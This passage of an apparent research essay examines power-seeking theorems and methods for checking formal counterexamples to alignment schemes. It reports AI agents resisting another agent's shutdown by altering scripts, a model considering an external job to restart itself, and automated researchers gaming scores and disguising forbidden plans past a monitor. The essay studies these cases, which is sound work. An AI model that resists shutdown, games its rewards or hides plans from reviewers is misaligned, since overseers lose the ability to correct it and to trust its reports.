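3. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other state's reward again and again. If it is patient enough, it now prefers to carry on.
4. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

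With three such states the proportion is again 3/4, this time among goals that fit the training data.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask others to relax them. One assumption, which looks harmless, is that rewards are never negative. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and we subtract 2 from each, shutting down gives the agent a reward of at least -2, once, while continuing gives at most -1 at every step, so every sufficiently patient agent shuts down. In the earlier model of Turner and colleagues, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward at every step forever, so subtracting 2 from every reward would not change the agent's choice. Both models describe shutdown, and neither is obviously the right one for a language model whose operators end a session.

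They also assume that the agent can't reach any familiar state from the new situation. This assumption fits CoinRun better than it fits an AI assistant, which would probably learn of its shutdown from a message or file much like those it saw in training. If designers include shutdown requests in training, the agent's responses to them limit which goals are compatible with its training behavior, and the proof no longer covers those requests.

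The random choice of goal is still the weakest assumption, since it brings back the problem with the addition example. The paper answers the objection that the theorems ignore training, because it narrows the set of goals to those training could produce. But the proof gives each remaining goal an equal chance, so it doesn't account for which of them training is more likely to produce.

#### Moral understanding

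Thorstad's "amorality" challenge is that agents may have learned about morality as well as their task. Existing models can reproduce many human moral judgements, so Thorstad thinks researchers need an argument before assuming that a much more capable system would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering humanity, or would see it and not care. In one informal test, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research.

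This is decent evidence that the model understands the moral point, but weaker evidence about what such a system would do under pressure, when nobody is asking it about ethics. Still, the theorem provides no evidence to the contrary, because shuffling treats rewards for curing patients and for harming them as equally likely.

A defender can take a more modest position. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) cautions that if most goals favour seeking power, developers should hesitate, before they first deploy an agent, to be very confident that training has removed the tendency. This doesn't assume that alignment will fail. On this reading, the count of goals that favour seeking power is a starting point that evidence about training can override. It could justify testing an agent before deployment, but not a forecast that the agent will resist.

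### Is keeping options open the same as seeking power over people?

Thorstad's remaining challenge, "premise shifting", is that the theorems support a claim about keeping options open, while the case for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that avoids shutdown need not threaten anyone, since it might only want to finish a harmless task, such as a spreadsheet. Thorstad would find more money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too.

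Part of the trouble is the word "power". Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over a range of reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for its current state, and the fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the hallway example has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The workshop has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

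This calculation doesn't include people, so a robot in the workshop has more power than one that has shut down, even though it hasn't taken any from anybody. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in this sense in order to help humanity or save the whales. If power means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, an agent that likes shutdown best could even seek power by shutting itself down.

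#### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects and asks what follows. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. These desires assign a value to every complete way the world could go, so they may cover the means Sia uses as well as the results.

In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, and some further assumptions about the sampling, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act, and about 33% and 29% chances of choosing the other two. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that preserve Sia's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later.

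The last of these matches the hallway example, where one door leaves a later choice among three rooms and the other leaves none. Gallow objects to the name "power". A bias towards more choices isn't a general bias towards survival or resources, although they may coincide in a particular case. The bias towards predictability could even favour shutdown, because if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, its survival may leave more to chance than its shutdown.

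Like the shuffles, Gallow's sampling treats the values Sia assigns to any two worlds as unrelated, even if the worlds differ only in the position of one paperclip. Real agents presumably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow's result therefore shows how little follows from complete ignorance about an agent's goals, and it is less useful for predicting how a trained agent will behave.

#### When power is nearly absolute

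Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of power-seeking and tries to state what is right about it. In Tarsney's framework, an agent compares options by the outcomes it could bring about from each. If one option offers everything another does and more, it is at least as good for any goal. But in many pairs, each option offers something the other doesn't. For example, a job in a hospital and a job in a bank each lead to opportunities that the other doesn't, and nobody can say which gives someone more power without knowing that person's goals. Tarsney proves that an agent's options can't all be ranked by power, or by any other goal that is useful for most ends.

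This limit matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and an agent values each at a random number between 0 and 1. It can either settle for the best of four particular outcomes or bid for control. If the bid succeeds, it can choose any of the 100, and if the bid fails, it gets something worth 0.

| Chance that the bid succeeds | Share of goals that favour the bid |
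|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 6% |

For the remaining 4% in the top row, the best outcome is already among the four, so the agent is indifferent. An observer can predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals when success is nearly certain, but by the same reasoning, most agents will not try when the chance of success is 50%. This argument gives more reason to worry about much more capable systems than about today's.

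Tarsney's result also depends on what counts as an outcome. An agent that has seized control can still cure diseases or give people back their freedom, but it can't bring about a world in which it never seized control. If that is the outcome it wants most, as Thorstad cares about not robbing banks, then seizing control rules it out. The result is therefore strongest for agents that care only about the final state of the world, and whether training produces such agents again depends on what goals it gives them.

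### Shutdown experiments and the premises they test

Experiments on language models avoid some of these difficulties because they observe trained systems directly. In 2026, researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford assigned AI agents to monitor another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the other system's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Some tried to alter the shutdown scripts, and some gave ethical reasons or spoke of a right to self-defence. One agent compared the shutdown to murder if it destroyed data tied to the other system's memory or identity.

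This result is a problem for plans to have one AI system control another's off switch, but it is only weak support for the power-seeking theorems. In the theorems, an agent avoids its *own* shutdown because shutdown closes off its options. These agents were protecting a partner, and the reasons they gave had nothing to do with keeping their options open. Those reasons may not be the real ones, but that wouldn't make the result stronger evidence for the theorems.

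A theorem about most reward functions doesn't predict that most runs of a few particular models will end in resistance, so the 38.3% figure neither confirms nor refutes it. The experiment bears more directly on Thorstad's point about morality. Agents that use moral concepts may still interfere with an off switch, and may do so on what look like moral grounds. Designers who want an agent to understand ethics and accept human control have to train for both, because the first doesn't guarantee the second.

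An incident at OpenAI is closer to the theorems' subject. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal model working as a researcher's assistant. It read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down the instance it was running on. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but dropped the idea and instead saved handover notes, warned the researcher of the interruption and requested a missing access key. Once it had the key, it changed its own configuration and moved to the new environment.

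Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this did not yet amount to misalignment, but that a model which thinks about shutdown and prepares for it could make other incidents more serious. Both points seem right. The model looked for a way to carry on, as the theorems would suggest for an agent with work to finish. But it kept its options open by asking a person for help, so the premise about power over people needs separate evidence. We can't tell from one incident how often models would seek power over people instead.

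A more direct test would vary the model's goal, as the theorems do. Researchers could give the same model many different tasks, announce partway through each that it will be shut down, and record how often it interferes. They could then repeat the runs with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. If the interference disappeared, the model had probably interfered only because it hadn't been told to allow the shutdown. If the interference continued across most tasks, that would be strong evidence that goals in general lead the model to resist, and not one badly worded task.

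### What the theorem refutes

The theorem of Turner and colleagues refutes the claim that only an unusual goal would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and with it the argument that almost any goal would be safe with an off switch attached. The refutation holds for optimal agents in environments that meet the symmetry condition, and Turner and Tadepalli's result extends it to many agents that are far from optimal.

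Few designers would now defend their scheme that way, however. They would say that they train the agent to accept shutdown, whatever its task. The theorem is relevant to that version because it identifies a pressure that the training has to overcome, but it isn't a counterexample. A counterexample would have to describe a goal that the training could plausibly produce and that leads the agent to resist shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar come closest to providing one, but their proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a goal.

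Both sides can therefore accept the proofs and still disagree about whether to build the agent. Better evidence about which goals training produces could resolve that disagreement, but more theorems about orbits probably would not.

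## Checking a counterexample that an AI supplies

Suppose an AI system returns a Lean file presented as a refutation of an alignment scheme's safety claim, and several kernels accept it. The people who asked for it can then stop worrying about whether the proof is valid. They still have to find out what the file refutes, but they can do most of that work without following the proof.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think that formal work is comparatively easy to check. People have a decent record of judging whether mathematics is correct, even without a proof assistant, whereas disagreements in philosophy and politics tend to persist. There is also usually some evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so more depends on checking the work itself. But Carlsmith counts "formalizing alignment-relevant concepts more clearly"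 as conceptual research, so people still have to judge the formal statement themselves.

### Reading the statement apart from the proof

The file has to refute the exact statement that people asked about. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a strict way to ensure this. Their benchmark asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean, and a checker compares each submission with a trusted copy. The theorem and every definition it depends on must match the copy exactly. If only the theorem had to match, a system could keep the wording of the quiz claim but redefine W, the condition of the things that should be left alone, so that every answer changed W.

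AI systems sometimes alter the statement they are asked to prove. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed 50 theorems, mostly into false ones, locked the changed statements and asked a language model to prove them. In 100 runs, the model usually returned the file unchanged, but once it restored an assumption that the researchers had removed, and their tool rejected the file. Restoring the assumption might have been a helpful correction, but the result would then have been about a different claim.

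*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a reading procedure for AI judges that people could also use. The judge lists the conditions and conclusions of the informal text as separate items and deletes the proofs from the formal version. It then checks what remains for each item and for any added or missing conditions. For the quiz scheme, the list would include a question, an answer, some scores and a policy with the best average. It might not include "at least one score", because the designers never wrote that down. Readers tend to miss such conventions, so it helps to test the definitions too.

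### Small tests of the definitions

*Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements, which are simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right, and 608 statements that develop its new definitions for reuse. Together they make up more than a third of the collection, and contributors have proved about 98% of them. If someone disproves an easy case that is known to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

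Three tests would suit the quiz claim:

- If the questioner gives a 9 at every step, the average is 9.
- A plain correct answer leaves the questioner's savings alone.
- At least one possible answer changes something on the list.

The first test fails for an episode of length zero, where Lean evaluates the average as 0, so running it would have exposed that mistake before anyone searched for counterexamples. The second catches a definition of harm so broad that every answer counts as harmful. The third catches the opposite error, where no answer can be harmful, for example because an answer is defined as a single letter.

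*Formal Conjectures* also requires a review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The project runs the prover AlphaProof on new submissions, and provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection. Any result on an open problem prompts a manual inspection. It is worth attempting both a proof and a disproof of a safety claim too, because a claim that a prover can establish in seconds may have contradictory assumptions. The project's own audit showed that mistakes still get through these checks.

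### Finding what the counterexample depends on

A reader can learn a lot by changing one detail of a counterexample at a time and checking whether it still works. The zero-length episode fails once there is a single score, but the manipulative answer still works with a longer episode, a different question or slightly different marks, as long as the frightened questioner still prefers it.

Che and colleagues automate a similar test for theorems. One of their examples is a function that forces a number x into the range from lo to hi. A theorem says that the result never exceeds hi, assuming that lo is at most hi. When a reviewer drops the assumption, the tool finds a counterexample with lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, where the function returns 1. So the theorem needs the assumption, which is also natural, since a range can't start above its end. A companion theorem makes the same assumption and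 says that the result is never below lo, but its proof works without the assumption.

They ran such tests on 1,527 formal statements already labeled for faithfulness. The tests found a counterexample or contradictory assumptions in 47 statements, 45 of which were labeled unfaithful. But the tests caught only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, or 8% if an unnecessary assumption also counted as a warning sign. Most of the unfaithful statements that the tests missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, an error nobody can detect without the informal text.

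The high success rate on the 47 wouldn't carry over to alignment. Most of the statements were AI translations of textbook exercises. Textbook exercises are nearly always true, so a counterexample to the Lean version almost certainly meant a bad translation. A safety claim may itself be false, in which case even a faithful formalization has counterexamples.

### Repairing the statement and searching again

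Once readers know what the counterexample depends on, they can make the smallest fair repair and run the search again. If the search returns a similar counterexample, the repair probably didn't fix the underlying problem. If it returns nothing, readers should ask for an example of a system that meets all the assumptions, in case no such system exists.

A repair can also invalidate earlier checks. Suppose somebody rewrites the function in the range example to apply the two limits in the opposite order. The results are the same when lo is at most hi and different otherwise. Every proof in the file still compiles, and a diff shows one changed line, but anyone who approved the theorems about this function approved them for the old version.

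Che and colleagues compared 229 pairs of consecutive revisions to files in Mathlib and found that 118 of 12,898 theorem statements had changed, counting changes to the definitions behind them. Comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of these. Many of the changes were harmless, but someone had to look at them to know that. Repairs to a formalized alignment scheme are likely to change definitions, such as what counts as deceiving someone, so the small tests need repeating after each repair.

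### Comparing independent formalizations

A second person or AI system can formalize the scheme from its written description, without seeing the first formalization. If the counterexample refutes both formalizations, it is less likely to depend on one formalizer's choices.

Erdős Problem 741 shows how much those choices can matter. It concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that are in the set. As one counts higher, this share may approach a limit or keep rising and falling. If it keeps rising and falling, mathematicians can use its upper or lower long-run value instead. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved one part of the problem for the exact limit and proved it for the upper value, while the version with the lower value is still open. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the conjecture was false.

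A Lean proof that two formalizations are equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two false statements are logically equivalent. The quiz claim is false with or without the requirement of at least one score, because the manipulative answer refutes both versions. Lean could therefore prove the two versions equivalent, even though only one of them covers the zero-length episode. *Beyond Compilation* requires each proof of equivalence to use the statement it starts from. This prevents empty proofs when both statements are true, but not when both are false, because anything follows from a false statement.

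Asking for a case on which the two versions differ is more informative. *Counterexample-Carrying FormalRx* proposes that an AI system that reports a mistranslation should also supply a small Lean-checked certificate that separates the written statement from the intended one. For the quiz claim, the zero-length episode could be the separating case. In a trial with 204 examples, Lean accepted 33 certificates from GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and 48 after one round of feedback from Lean. Only 13 passed a strict measure that also required the model to identify the direction of the difference correctly.

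Current models would presumably do better, but a model that chooses its own version of the intended statement may still choose an easy one. In the trial, Lean accepted 33 certificates when the model chose the version and only 21 when the version was given. A certificate can also show only that two statements differ, not which of them the designers meant.

Another way to compare meanings is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses a translator that sees only the Lean statement, then checks whether the translation and the textbook claim imply each other. This restriction matters because a translator that had read the textbook might fill in from memory a condition missing from the Lean statement.

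In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) add a further step, in which an AI model formalizes a text, translates the result back and formalizes it again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, which are worded more like a safety policy than most mathematics is. According to a separate language model, meaning drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the check as in rules that passed.

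When the two versions disagree, an AI judge looks for the first faulty translation, and the system redoes the work from there. This repair method was the most effective with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, but not with GPT-5.2. Amrollahi and colleagues caution that two versions can agree and both be wrong. The repairs are designed only to produce agreement, so agreement after a repair is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt.

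A reader can also ask what else would follow from the formal statement. Mohammad and Sheikh built an automated test that compares what a formal statement implies, and what implies it, with what the informal text would lead a reader to expect. It detected 89.6% of altered statements with a false-alarm rate of 3%, while an AI judge detected 63.3%. The alterations were deliberate and of known types, so naturally occurring mistakes may be harder to catch. A reader can also make this comparison without software. For example, the colleague's version of the quiz claim implies that a system which never receives a score is safe whatever it does, and no designer would have agreed to that.

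### How far to trust an AI judge

All of this takes time, so people will be tempted to ask another AI system whether the statement is faithful. *Beyond Compilation* tested a rule that accepts a Lean translation only if it compiles and two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, each give it at least 9 out of 10. The rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (92%). Pairs of human reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases, so the rule's agreement is about as high as one could hope for.

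The judges were less reliable when they rejected a translation, however. The human majority confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. Rejections by GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, were even less reliable when it graded translations by newer models. Of 54 that it rejected, a further AI review found real errors in only four, although one of the reviewing models had written some of the translations. This matters because anyone who wants to dismiss a counterexample as spurious will need a verdict of "unfaithful".

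AI judges also perform worse on harder material. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human labels on mathematics from graduate textbooks. GPT-5.2 agreed with the labels on 80% of the theorem-like statements and 86% of the definitions. A smaller judge trained for the task scored 84% on an earlier benchmark but only 56% on the graduate-level statements.

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, asked models to identify which parts of a formal statement were wrong. GPT-6 Astra distinguished faithful statements from unfaithful ones with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A person who corrects the defects a model reports should therefore ask it to check the corrected statement again.

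They also took 85 statements that were faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another, and removed the surrounding text that showed which reading was meant. The model identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. When the researchers put back text that fixed the meaning, the model classified both readings correctly 96.9% of the time. It could apply a definition well, but often failed to detect that one was missing.

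Proposals for alignment schemes often leave their main terms undefined, so before asking a judge for a verdict, a reader could ask it to describe one reading of the proposal on which the statement is faithful and another on which it isn't. If both sound reasonable, the designers have to say which they meant.

### When finding refutations pays

An AI system that is rewarded for each accepted refutation gains as much from finding a misstatement in the formalization as from finding a real flaw in the scheme. Misstatements are often easier to find, so training could teach the system to look for them. It could also teach the system to present them as serious flaws.

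Nobody has shown this happening with alignment schemes, but automated researchers have tried to game similar rewards. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker teacher. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to give that answer. On a coding task, another copy ran the code it was meant to assess and read off the result. Both tricks raised the score without answering the research question, as a spurious counterexample would. The researchers caught and disqualified them, and Anthropic concluded that people must inspect the methods as well as the results.

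A later experiment found relatively little cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against problems such as deception, and an AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases the system had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten it had copied the format of the test, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its task. But Chen and colleagues point out that their systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that optimized harder for reward could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

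Repeated attempts would be a problem for refutations too. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one spurious counterexample in 20, a system that submits 50 of them has about a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers therefore need to know how many candidates the system produced, not just how convincing the best one looks.

The people running the search could also write the formal statement themselves, or have a different system write it, so that the critic can't choose an easy target. They could withhold the reward until the counterexample, or a close variant, has survived a fair repair of the statement. The critic would then still earn a reward for the manipulative answer, but not for the zero-length episode. A second AI system could argue that the counterexample is spurious, but if it earned a reward for each successful defence, it would have the opposite bias and might add assumptions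 until the claim was vacuous.

### The constant reward

The second counterexample to the quiz scheme, in which the questioner gives every answer 5 out of 10, is a good test of the procedure because it is easy to dismiss. The designers' own claim covered every optimal policy, so the counterexample isn't a mistranslation. The small tests of the definitions don't reveal a problem either, if there is at least one score.

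Changing the details shows what the counterexample depends on. The length of the episode, the question, and the choice of 5 or 7 as the constant mark don't matter. But if one harmless answer gets a 6 while the rest get a 5, the harmful answer is no longer optimal. So the counterexample depends on a tie for the best score. It also depends on a questioner who would act on the advice.

The obvious repair is to require at least two different scores. This rules out constant rewards, but the next search might return an answer key. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and a program gives 10 to any answer that contains "Canberra" and 0 to all others:

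| Answer | Constant reward | Answer key | Frightened questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| "Canberra. Your bank is about to fail, so move your money tomorrow." | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| "Sydney" | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The harmful answer is still optimal under the answer key. This case is much harder to dismiss because many real quizzes use answer keys, and this one distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The repair addressed the constant score, but the tie caused the problem.

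The designers could instead require a single best answer. That would exclude almost every real quiz, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" deserve the same mark. The claim would still fail, because the frightened questioner has a single favourite answer, the false warning.

A better repair weakens the conclusion to say that at least one optimal policy is harmless, so the system never has to do harm to get the best score. This fits the designers' original argument that the system has no motive to influence later events. The constant reward and answer key examples are consistent with the weaker claim, but the frightened questioner example refutes it.

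The next step is to retell the case as events in a real deployment. Doing this for the constant reward did not settle whether the counterexample refutes the scheme, because the outcome depended partly on how the system behaved before training. If the system already had a habit of giving alarming financial advice, the constant reward would not discourage it. Nor would the reward encourage the habit in a system that lacked it. The designers therefore have to say whether they expected training to remove harmful habits or only to avoid creating them.

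It is best to ask the scheme's proposers before showing them the counterexample, when they don't yet know which answer would protect their scheme. Such questions can also improve the original text. The maintainer of the Erdős problems website regularly clarifies problems after formalizers report what they have found, according to *Formal Conjectures*.

If the designers expected the training to remove harmful habits, the answer key is a genuine counterexample, and the constant reward was a crude version of it. If they expected only that the training wouldn't create such habits, neither case counts against the scheme. They should still withdraw the claim that *no* optimal policy affects the world, because their argument never supported it. The constant reward, though apparently trivial, shows that a policy can have no motive to do harm without having a motive to avoid it.

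They could try to close the gap by deducting a mark for anything beyond the answer. Under the answer key, "Canberra" would then score 10 and the version with the warning would score 9. With the frightened questioner, deducting one mark would only produce another tie.
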